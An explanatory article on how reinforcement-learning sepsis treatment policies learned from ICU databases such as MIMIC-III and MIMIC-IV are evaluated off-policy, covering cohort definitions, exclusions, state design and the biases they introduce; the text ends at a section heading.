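# Evaluating treatment policies learned from intensive-care databases

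## How is a treatment policy evaluated on old intensive-care records?

A treatment policy is a rule for treating patients. Evaluating one on old intensive-care records means estimating how patients would have fared under that rule, using records of patients whom doctors treated differently. The rule usually comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose effects may be delayed. A program analyzes thousands of stored hospital stays and derives a rule that gives a dose for each state a patient can be in. A second calculation, on the same kind of records, scores the rule. Most of this research concerns two treatments for sepsis. Much of it copies the design of the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

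### Sepsis and its two treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that follows a severe infection. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and requires a suspected infection and evidence of failing organs. Doctors give antibiotics and try to remove the source of the infection. They also support the circulation, first with intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and then, if the vessels stay too wide, with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing them. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, describe this order of treatment and note how much clinicians differ in the amount of fluid they give and in the timing and dose of vasopressors.

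Judging these doses one at a time makes little sense, because each dose changes the patient's condition before the doctor chooses the next one. Fluid that raises blood pressure now can collect in the tissues and harm the organs later, and giving a vasopressor early may reduce the amount of fluid the patient needs. The outcome that matters, death or survival, may come days after the decisions that led to it. Shorter-term targets are a poor substitute because, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, keeping blood pressure at a given level may not be associated with better survival.

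Decades of trials have left basic questions about treating sepsis open. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists among them how much fluid an individual patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when to start them. Because doctors disagree and treat similar patients differently, their records hold some information about the effects of alternative treatments.

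### The records and who may use them

Five public databases supply nearly all the data. Most sepsis policies are learned from MIMIC-III, which comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 53,423 intensive care unit (ICU) stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, and report that 11.5% of adult patients died in hospital. An average hospital admission has 4,579 charted observations, such as hourly heart rates, and 380 laboratory results. The hospital changed its record system during those years, which affected the data on fluid intake, half of what a sepsis policy decides. According to Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, the two systems stored these data so differently that they could not be combined in one table.

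MIMIC-IV follows MIMIC-III and comes from the same hospital. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people from 2008 to 2022. Both databases cover 2008 to 2012, so if a policy is trained on one and tested on the other, some patients may appear in both the training and test data. The version also matters, because version 1.0 contained no deaths after discharge. When version 2.0 added them, the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844.

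The eICU Collaborative Research Database (eICU-CRD) covers more hospitals but has more gaps. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report over 200,000 stays from 2014 and 2015 in 335 units at 208 US hospitals, all customers of a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. Some units never connected their laboratory or another data source to the service, so their patients' records lack that type of data even where staff took the measurements. A missing dose in such a record does not necessarily mean that the patient received none.

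The remaining two databases are European. AmsterdamUMCdb holds 23,172 adult admissions to intensive care and high-dependency units in Amsterdam between 2003 and 2016. HiRID, which Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) released as *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, comes from the Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. It covers almost 34,000 admissions between January 2008 and June 2016, with 681 variables and, according to PhysioNet, one entry every two minutes.

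PhysioNet, an online repository, distributes all of these databases except AmsterdamUMCdb, for which researchers apply separately. To download MIMIC or eICU-CRD, a researcher completes a course on research with human subjects, applies for credentials and signs a data use agreement. For HiRID, the contributors also review the request. Approval used to take a week or more, but in June 2026 PhysioNet warned applicants in its *2026 News* (2026) of significant delays after staffing changes. The PhysioNet licence limits the data to scientific research and forbids any attempt to identify a patient. It also forbids sharing access with anyone else, including online services. In September 2025, PhysioNet reminded users in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that they may not send the records to third parties through programming interfaces.

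These terms explain why a paper on sepsis policies almost never comes with its data. A cleaned file with one row per patient per time step still contains real people's laboratory values and outcomes. The MIMIC guidelines therefore treat every derived dataset and model as sensitive, and researchers are asked to share them only on PhysioNet under the original agreement. The licence does require its holders to publish their code. Imperial College London accordingly offers the *AI Clinician* code on its release page and sends readers elsewhere for the records. The AI Clinician paper also came with lists of anonymous patient identifiers, which help outsiders select the same patients. Outsiders still have to rebuild everything between the raw tables and the published number.

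### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning divides a hospital stay into time steps. The state *s*ₜ summarizes the patient's condition at step *t* with vital signs, laboratory values, age and perhaps earlier treatment. The action *a*ₜ is the treatment given in that step, and the reward *r*ₜ is a number for how desirable the immediate result is. In sepsis research, the reward is often zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. A trajectory is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards.

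A policy, π, is a rule that gives a treatment, or probabilities over treatments, for each state. The behaviour policy is the clinicians' pattern of treatment. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers estimate it from the records, for instance by counting how often patients in a given state got each dose.

Two quantities measure success. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

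R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The value of a policy is its expected return, that is, the average return over the patients it would treat:

V(π) = E[R], with treatment following π

When the only reward is +100 for survival or −100 for death at the end, a policy's value is little more than a rescaled mortality rate. Gottesman and colleagues approximate it as V ≈ γᵀ × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m), where γ is the discount factor, *m* is the share of patients who die and *T* is the average number of steps. Their patients had a mortality of 21% and an average of 13 steps, so with γ = 0.95 the value of the clinicians' policy is about 30.

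In a computer game, a researcher can estimate the value of a new policy by running it for many rounds and averaging the returns. Doing the same in intensive care would mean giving critically ill people doses from an untested rule. Doctors first need some evidence that the rule is at least as good as current practice, and the only source of that evidence is the records. Estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation.

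Treatment policies are hard to evaluate on old records because the records show only what happened after the dose the doctor chose, not what would have happened after a different one. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had received minimal treatment, so the algorithm had no examples of it ending badly. A clinician can spot that mistake at once, but a subtler one could go unnoticed in a policy with a high score.

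### From raw record to final number

The AI Clinician is an example of the whole procedure. Komorowski and colleagues started with the adults in MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They excluded patients with no record of fluid intake or of survival. They also excluded patients whose doctors had apparently stopped trying to save them, because a dose of zero means something different for them. They inferred this when a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when the observation period ended, and died within 24 hours of that time. This left 17,083 admissions, and the patient died within 90 days in 18.9% of them.

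From each admission, Komorowski and colleagues kept up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in steps of 4 hours. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reran the released code for *Trajectory Inspection* and found a window from 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after it, and 47 variables where the original paper has 48. Within each step, Komorowski's group averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. If a value was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps from similar records. Four hours is a long time in intensive care, and in 2019 the group conceded that the step was "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise with the data available.

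The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the 4-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state. Two patients in the same state count as identical, whatever happened to them the day before. This is the Markov assumption that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. Two further states, for death and discharge, end the trajectory.

The group defined each action by the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in that step. Each treatment had five levels, none and the four quartiles of the doses above zero, giving 25 combinations. The top fluid level started at 530 millilitres in four hours and had no upper limit. The reward at the end of a trajectory was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a late death weighed nearly as much as an early one.

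The learning itself is bookkeeping. On a random 80% of the admissions, the group counted how often patients in state *s* who received action *a* moved on to each state *s′*, and turned the counts into probabilities T(s′ | s, a). They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors do use. Policy iteration then found the best action for each state. The method begins with a random policy and works out the value of every state under it from the equation

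V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all next states *s′* and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. It then switches each state to the action with the highest expected value, recomputes, and repeats until no switch brings an improvement. The product is a table with one recommended dose of each treatment for each of the 750 states.

The group scored this table on the other 20% of admissions using weighted importance sampling (WIS), an estimator that reweights recorded patients by how well their treatment matches the new policy. If the policy always gave its preferred dose, a patient whose doctor departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. For scoring, the group therefore had the policy give its preferred dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. They resampled the patients many times to see how much the estimate varied. They also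 repeated the whole process, including the clustering, to produce 500 models, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

Choosing the best of 500 models by their scores on one set of patients favours models that scored well on those patients by chance, so a test on other records was essential. The group used the private Philips archive, of which eICU-CRD is a public sample. They excluded 331 of its 459 ICUs because of uneven recording, which left 79,073 admissions. The archive does not include 90-day survival, so they used death in hospital instead.

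On these records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for the doctors (54.7 to 58.8), on a scale from −100 to +100. Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the policy's treatment is "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the policy.

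The approximation from Gottesman and colleagues converts these values into mortality rates. The AI Clinician group reported in 2019 that trajectories in its data averaged about 14 steps. If those in the test archive were of similar length, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 17%, close to the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. No treatment for sepsis has had nearly so large an effect, and the group noted in its paper that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed. It seems very unlikely that better dosing of two old treatments would prevent nine deaths in ten, so some of the gap probably comes from the scoring method. The group presented the work as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and other researchers soon disputed the result.

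Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the private archive, but they can follow the same route with the public databases. On the way to a number of their own they have to settle:

1. which database to use, and which version of it (between versions 2.2 and 3.0, MIMIC-IV grew from 73,181 ICU stays to 94,458);
2. which patients count as having sepsis, and whom to exclude;
3. how many hours around the onset to keep, and how long a time step should be;
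4. which measurements to include, and what to put in the gaps;
5. how to turn the measurements into a state, whether by clustering or, as Raghu and colleagues did, by feeding the continuous values to a neural network;
6. which treatments the policy controls, and where one dose level ends and the next begins;
7. which outcome earns the reward, how large the reward is and how steeply to discount it (Raghu and colleagues used death in hospital and ±15 on the same database);
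8. which learning algorithm to run, and how rare a treatment may be before the policy may no longer choose it;
9. how to estimate the behaviour policy, and how far to soften the new one;
10. which estimator to trust, for example WIS or the doubly robust estimator (DR) that Raghu and colleagues chose, which combines importance weights with a learned model of returns;
11. which of many trained models to report, and on whose records to score it.

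## Who counts as a patient with sepsis?

Doctors have no reliable test for sepsis, and hospital diagnosis codes miss some cases. Researchers learning a treatment policy must therefore first write a query that identifies septic patients from antibiotics, cultures and signs of organ failure. Nearly every group cites the same definition, Sepsis-3, but their cohorts from one database, MIMIC-III, range in size from 5,366 to 20,944.

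### The Sepsis-3 rule and the SOFA score

The first consensus criteria, from 1992, relied on general signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate or an abnormal temperature, in a patient with a suspected or proven infection. They defined organ dysfunction so loosely that reported incidence and mortality could vary three- to tenfold, according to *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 task force tried to fix this by defining sepsis as a suspected infection with a related rise of two or more points in the SOFA score.

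The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: the lungs (blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied), clotting (platelets), the liver (bilirubin), the circulation (blood pressure and vasopressors), the brain (level of consciousness) and the kidneys (creatinine or urine output). A healthy person scores 0 and the maximum is 24.

Treatment affects the score. In the original version, any dose of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, scores at least 3 points. A patient with a suspected infection usually qualifies as soon as a doctor starts the drug, while a similar patient whose doctor waits may not. Vasopressors, one of the two treatments that a sepsis policy controls, therefore also help determine which patients are in its training data.

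### From the rule to a query

No field in MIMIC-III records that a doctor suspected an infection. Komorowski's and Raghu's groups both inferred suspicion from an antibiotic prescription and a culture of body fluid. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours, and if the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. MIMIC-III gives only the date of a prescription, so a 24-hour limit can be wrong by most of a day.

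*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), a benchmark built on MIMIC-IV, accepted either an antibiotic or a positive culture. This is looser than the earlier rule because one event is enough, but stricter because a culture counts only if something grew. The paper reports that 66.3% of its patients received antibiotics. Under the earlier rule that figure would be 100%, so a third of this cohort may not have qualified. The table is hard to interpret, however. It reports that 16.9% of patients received vasopressors but that 23.3% received vasopressors, antibiotics and mechanical ventilation together, and these cannot both be shares of the same patients.

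The rule requires a rise in SOFA from baseline, but the records usually begin at hospital admission, so the baseline is unknown. The task force suggested assuming zero for patients with no known organ trouble. Many researchers, including Komorowski's and Raghu's groups, assume zero for everyone. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* points out that a "change of two points" then just means a score of two. A patient with long-standing kidney disease and a creatinine of 2 mg/dL has those two points before any infection begins, so a suspected infection puts them in the cohort even if no organ has got worse.

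Parts of the SOFA score are often missing too. Doctors measure bilirubin or arterial oxygen when they have a reason to, and many queries score a missing component as zero, as if the organ were healthy. Huang and colleagues filled the gaps, partly with values from similar patients, before computing SOFA, so a patient could gain points for a test that nobody ran. Missing lactate values cause a similar problem for septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, because its definition includes high blood lactate. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* (2019) tested a version of the definition that dropped this requirement when lactate was missing.

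Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins, so researchers use the time of suspected infection, the time the SOFA score rises, or the earlier of the two. Komorowski's and Raghu's groups used the time of suspected infection, which they set at the antibiotic or the culture, whichever came first. *Sepsis-3 onset*, a version of the public MIMIC-IV query adapted for MIMIC-III, also uses the time of suspected infection. It accepts a qualifying SOFA score from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after. Huang and colleagues dated onset by the rise in SOFA but centred their data window on the suspected infection.

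When a score becomes available only after onset, the query selects patients using information their doctors did not yet have. *Time-dependent associations of documented low-dose aspirin administration with 28-day mortality*, an October 2026 study, warns that its starting time is "not proof that eligibility was established at the start of follow-up". The problem is worse for fluid and vasopressor policies, most of which are trained on data that begin 24 hours before onset. For part of that time, a doctor using the policy would not have known that it applied to the patient.

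Few patients have data for all of the usual 72-hour window. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports 984,010 hourly steps for 20,587 admissions, an average of about 48 hours each. Huang and colleagues ended their window 72 hours after the infection instead of 48, so it includes more of the recovery and more of the decisions to stop treatment.

Many patients also have more than one ICU stay. Fang, Ravindra and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Analyzing Sepsis States*, found 16,546 patients with 20,944 stays in MIMIC-III. Counting stays instead of patients lowers measured hospital mortality, because a person can survive several stays but die in only one. If researchers also split the data at random by stay, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify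 High-risk States and Treatments*, avoided both problems by keeping only the first ICU stay. Komorowski and colleagues dropped readmissions from the Philips archive, where data from successive stays might have been mixed up, but did not list readmission as an exclusion in MIMIC-III.

The database version caps all these counts. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) used MIMIC-IV 2.0, which covers 2008 to 2019. The same query on version 3.1 would add three years of patients.

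### Do different versions of the rule find the same patients?

Two cohorts of equal size can contain different patients. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (2026) measured the overlap between the cohorts identified by the original SOFA score and its new version, SOFA-2. It applied both scores to 74,615 adults with suspected infection from MIMIC-IV, eICU-CRD and AmsterdamUMCdb. The sepsis classification was the same under both scores for 89.62% of the patients. SOFA-2 added 5,103 patients to the sepsis cohort and dropped 2,646.

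The 90% agreement between the two scores overstates how similar their cohorts are, because half of it comes from patients whom both scores reject. About 33,700 patients met both definitions and 41,450 met at least one, so the cohorts share 81% of their combined membership. Patients who met only one definition were less ill. In MIMIC-IV, 27.0% of those who met both definitions received vasopressors, compared with 14.8% of those who met only the SOFA-2 definition and 9.8% of those who met only the old one. The sickest patients, who account for most of the vasopressor decisions, therefore tend to stay in the cohort under either score.

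This comparison changed only the score. Two groups working independently may also differ on the infection rule, the baseline and how they handle gaps in the data, so their cohorts probably overlap less. Researchers can check this with code that Johnson (2018) released, which labels MIMIC-III patients under several definitions of sepsis, including Sepsis-3.

### Published cohorts and the gaps between them

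Most of the cohorts below are several years old, but researchers still use the design they share. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2025) uses the AI Clinician's 2018 definition on MIMIC-III. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) reuses the patient set of Raghu and colleagues. The table gives windows in hours before and after onset, or after suspected infection for Huang and colleagues.

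| Study | Database | Rule and window | Exclusions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Antibiotic and culture, SOFA of 2 or more; −24 to +48 | No record of fluids or of survival; treatment apparently withdrawn | 17,083 stays |
| Raghu and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Same rule and window | No fluids given; 8 or more of 47 variables missing | 17,898 patients |
| Peng and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Patient set of Raghu and colleagues | Missing values | 15,415 patients |
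| Ji and colleagues | MIMIC-III | AI Clinician code; −28 to +52 | As in that code | 20,090 stays |
| *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* | MIMIC-III | AI Clinician rule; −24 to +48 | No record of survival; treatment withdrawn | 20,587 stays |
| Fang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Sepsis-3 | Treatment withdrawn | 20,944 stays (16,546 patients) |
| Fatemi and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Sepsis-3 in the first ICU stay | Stays under 12 hours | 19,611 patients |
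| Gao | MIMIC-III | AI Clinician rule; −24 to +48 | As in that rule | 19,418 patients |
| Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi | MIMIC-IV 2.0 | Sepsis-3 in the first ICU stay; −24 to +48 | Stays under 12 hours; all but the medical ICU | 6,188 patients |
| Huang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Antibiotic or positive culture, SOFA up by 2; −24 to +72 | Deaths soon after admission; implausible fluid values | 35,239 (called both patients and stays) |

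Three more cohorts from MIMIC-III widen the range of sizes. Gottesman and colleagues had a cohort of 19,275. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) used only records from 2008 to 2012 and had a cohort of 7,956. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) included only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, which left 5,366.

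Some of the differences in cohort size are easy to explain. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi included only one type of ICU and one stay per patient, so their cohort is less than a fifth the size of the one in *MIMIC-Sepsis*. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) used fewer restrictions and found 30,440 patients in MIMIC-IV. Lu's group excluded the years before 2008, when the Boston hospital used its older record system.

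It is harder to explain why groups that follow the AI Clinician's rule do not get 17,083. Komorowski and colleagues kept 88.4% of their eligible patients, so their query must have returned about 19,300 stays before exclusions. Ji's group and *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* both had more than that in their final cohorts. Weaker exclusions alone cannot explain this, so their code or data must have admitted patients whom the original query missed.

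The code is one likely cause. Microsoft's *mimic sepsis*, a Python rewrite of the AI Clinician's cohort code, lists "numerous bug fixes". It also drops the original method of filling gaps in the data, on the grounds that nobody could reproduce its results. If a pipeline computes SOFA after filling the gaps, as Huang's does, a new filling method changes who qualifies. A paper that cites the AI Clinician's cohort may therefore rely on the original code or a corrected version, and readers need to know which. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites the original code, and Huang and colleagues drew on its method.

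*Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Song and Jordan, 2022) reports exactly 17,083 admissions. Anyone who starts from the published patient identifiers can easily match that number, but rerunning the patient-selection rules has been much less reliable.

Excluding patients with missing data can change the mix of patients in a cohort as well as their number. Peng and colleagues say that they used the same patient set as Raghu and colleagues but excluded patients with missing values, which would account for their cohort having 2,483 fewer people. Raghu's cohort had 2,315 deaths and Peng's had 1,880. If the smaller cohort is a subset of the larger, the exclusion removed 19% of the patients who died but only 13% of the survivors. The share who died fell from 12.9% to 12.2%. This small shift raises the estimated value of the clinicians' policy before anyone has trained a model.

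Cohort sizes differ even when studies count patients rather than stays. Fang's 20,944 stays came from 16,546 patients, while Fatemi and colleagues counted 19,611 patients in the same database, even though they included only those with sepsis in their first ICU stay. Fang's group excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn, which explains some of the difference, but the papers do not show how much.

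### Exclusions that depend on later events

Some exclusions in the table depend on what happened later, unlike an exclusion for age, which the doctor knows at the start. Fatemi's and Killian's groups required at least 12 hours of data, which excluded patients who died or left the ICU sooner. Huang and colleagues excluded patients who died soon after admission because early death might mean that doctors had withdrawn care. But it might also mean that the treatment failed, and those cases are the most useful for learning a policy for the first hours of sepsis.

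Requiring a treatment causes a different distortion. Jeter's rule kept a patient only if the doctor eventually gave both drugs. It excluded anyone who recovered on fluids alone, although that recovery is evidence that the patient did not need a vasopressor. Raghu's exclusion of patients who received no fluids distorts the data on fluids in the same way, but it probably affects fewer people, since most septic patients get some fluid. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi had no such rule, and 97.5% of their patients received fluids while 36.2% received vasopressors.

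In each case, the evaluation estimates how the policy would do in a group that doctors cannot identify when patients arrive, because they do not yet know whether a patient will live for 12 hours or go on to need both drugs.

### Patients on comfort care

For vasopressors, the most important exclusion is patients whom doctors have stopped trying to save. When a patient is dying despite treatment, doctors and family may agree to switch to comfort care. Staff then stop the vasopressors, and the patient usually dies within hours. In the database, this looks like a decision to give a dose of zero, followed by a death. Staff also stop vasopressors when a patient's blood pressure has recovered.

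How often this happens depends heavily on the hospital. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review in which the share of ICU deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients in the same state have their vasopressors stopped. Sixty are recovering, and 3 of them die because the drug was stopped too soon. The other 40 are on comfort care, and all of them die. Stopping the drug then appears to carry a 43% risk of death, although the risk for a recovering patient is 5%. An algorithm that maximizes survival will learn to keep the drug running, possibly long after the patient no longer needs it.

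Komorowski and colleagues warned that such cases would lead to "spurious actions in the AI policy". They excluded patients whose treatment seemed to have been withdrawn, meaning that vasopressors had been stopped by the end of the data and the patient died within a day. If all 43 deaths in the example meet this test, the exclusion removes the 40 patients on comfort care, but also the 3 whose doctors stopped the drug too soon. The remaining 57 patients all survived, so stopping the drug now appears to carry no risk.

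The bias therefore runs in opposite directions with and without the rule. Any rule that selects patients by a treatment and its outcome together will hide that treatment's failures. The AI Clinician's rule also misses some of its targets, such as comfort-care patients who never had a vasopressor or who died more than a day after the data ended. A timestamped order for comfort care would be a much better guide. Researchers could then end the trajectory at the order and keep everything the doctors did while they were still trying to save the patient. They would still have to decide what reward to give a trajectory that ends this way.

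*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* and Fang and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Raghu and colleagues list no such exclusion, so their results may differ from the AI Clinician's on when to stop vasopressors partly because the two groups kept different patients.

A policy that imitates doctors faces the reverse danger. It learns that doctors often stop vasopressors in the very sickest patients and recommends the same, rather than learning that stopping is deadly. Ren and Liao call this "toxic mimicry", and in August 2026 they published an attempt to detect it.

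The study trained two models on MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, using the AI Clinician's data pipeline but letting the doses vary continuously. The first, a Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT), predicts the doctor's next dose from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the future return. The second, the study's own model, HCT-RL, does not take earlier doses as input. It learns from outcomes as well as by imitation, gives more weight to unusual treatment decisions, and penalizes high value estimates for doses that the data do not support.

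MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.29 against 63.43. Both value estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns a policy's value function directly from recorded transitions.

Ren and Liao then altered the records of test patients to see how the recommended doses changed. Their main test varied lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen and which treatment guidelines use as a reason to intensify care. They set each patient's lactate to 15 levels in turn, from very low to very high, and changed nothing else. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily raised its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor, by about 10% in total. MedDT cut its dose by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly reversed the cut at the highest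 levels. The rank correlation between lactate and dose was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.

In a second test, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure, either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three got worse, while MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for patients with several worsening signs than for those with low blood pressure alone. A third test added random noise to creatinine, which they argue should hardly affect these doses. MedDT's recommendations changed by an average of 0.060 over five training runs on MIMIC-III, and HCT-RL's by 0.032.

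These results show that a model can score well on imitation and on FQE while responding to lactate in a way that no guideline supports. They are weaker evidence that comfort care is the cause. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, and they do not say how many patients they used or whether they applied the AI Clinician's exclusion for withdrawn treatment. If they applied it, the exclusion had already removed many of the suspect records. The lactate and blood-pressure results each come from a single training run, and Ren and Liao did not report the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

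Other explanations would also fit the lactate result. A record with very high lactate and otherwise unchanged measurements may describe a patient unlike any in the training data. MedDT's inputs also include earlier doses, which doctors chose for the patient's real lactate level. The two models differ in their inputs, their training goal and their use of a value function, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference matters. A more direct test would be to train MedDT with and without the patients who were probably on comfort care, and check whether the dose still falls at high lactate when those patients are excluded.

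## How do the choice of measurements, dose bins and time step change the learned policy?

The choice of measurements, the grouping of doses and the time between decisions can each substantially change the treatment a policy recommends, and the policy's estimated value may not reflect the change. In one experiment on MIMIC-III, rerunning the same program with different random seeds produced policies with similar estimated values but clearly different vasopressor doses.

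### What a state must contain

Off-policy evaluation compares patients in the same state who received different doses. The comparison is fair only if the state includes every confounder, meaning anything that both influenced the doctor's decision and affected the outcome. For example, sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so if the state leaves out severity, treatment looks harmful. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can show that the data include all the confounders. Clinicians have to judge that from what they know of the disease.

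Lu and colleagues add two requirements for the state. It should include anything that changes how well a treatment works, because a good policy's doses will depend on it, and enough of the patient's history for the Markov assumption to be roughly true. Past treatment matters for both reasons. A patient who has already had a lot of fluid is less likely to benefit from more, and doctors tend to give less.

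Suppose 200 patients have the same low blood pressure. Half have already had several litres of fluid and half have had none. Doctors give more fluid to 20 of the 100 who have already had a lot, and 12 of them survive. They give fluid to 80 of the 100 who have had none, and 72 survive. If the state leaves out earlier fluid, the two groups are pooled and 84 of the 100 treated patients survive, so a policy of giving everyone fluid appears to have a survival rate of 84%. If the treated patients are typical of their groups, the true rate is 75%, the average of 60% and 90%.

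Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived an exact condition for this problem in the case of a single decision. Write *h* for a patient's full history, π(a | h) for the probability that the new policy gives treatment *a*, and μ(a | h) for the probability that doctors give it. Each treatment then has a weight:

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

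When a state merges several histories, the records determine the new policy's value only if, for every treatment, all the merged histories have the same weight. In the example, the new policy gives everyone fluid, so the weight is 1/0.2 = 5 for patients who have already had a lot of fluid and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the others. Because these weights differ, the records can't determine the policy's value, even with more patients. The weights depend on the policy, so a state can be detailed enough to evaluate one policy but too coarse for another. A sepsis trajectory contains a dozen or more decisions, so the requirement is presumably harder to meet than in this one-decision example.

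### Choosing measurements and filling the gaps

Many groups begin with the AI Clinician's list of 47 or 48 variables. Gao kept 33 of them. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* also used 33, and found that adding five background features such as age and gender generally made a patient's next measurements easier to predict. *medR* (2026) uses 46 variables, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses 20. The list of 20 leaves out age, temperature and white blood cell count. Age affects survival, so if doctors also consider it when choosing a dose, this list is missing a confounder.

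Whichever measurements are chosen, most laboratory values are missing at any given time step, so most of the laboratory data a policy receives is filled in. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) reports a median missing rate of over 90% for laboratory variables in a public collection of ICU records labelled for sepsis.

Gao filled in missing values as the AI Clinician did, first carrying the last value forward for a period that depended on the variable, then using nearest-neighbour imputation from similar records. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) carries values forward and uses the variable's median when there is no value to carry. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* does the same but calculates the medians from the training patients only, which keeps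 information about test patients out of the training data.

Different methods of filling in missing measurements can put the same patient in different states. Suppose a patient's lactate was high at 6 a.m. and hasn't been measured since. If researchers carry the last value forward, the patient's lactate is still recorded as high at noon. If they carry values forward for only a few hours and then substitute the median, it is recorded as average. The policy may therefore recommend a different dose for the same patient.

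A missing value can also be informative, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *Missingness as Stability* (2019) found that patients' conditions develop differently in periods with many missing values than in periods with few. Adding information about missing values to the state could also improve a policy's estimated performance. A higher estimate does not prove that the policy is better, but this information, which is lost when every gap is filled, is worth keeping because a doctor's level of worry influences treatment and is related to the outcome. Whether the doctor ordered a test may therefore stand in for a confounder that the database does not record.

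### When the state contains the treatment

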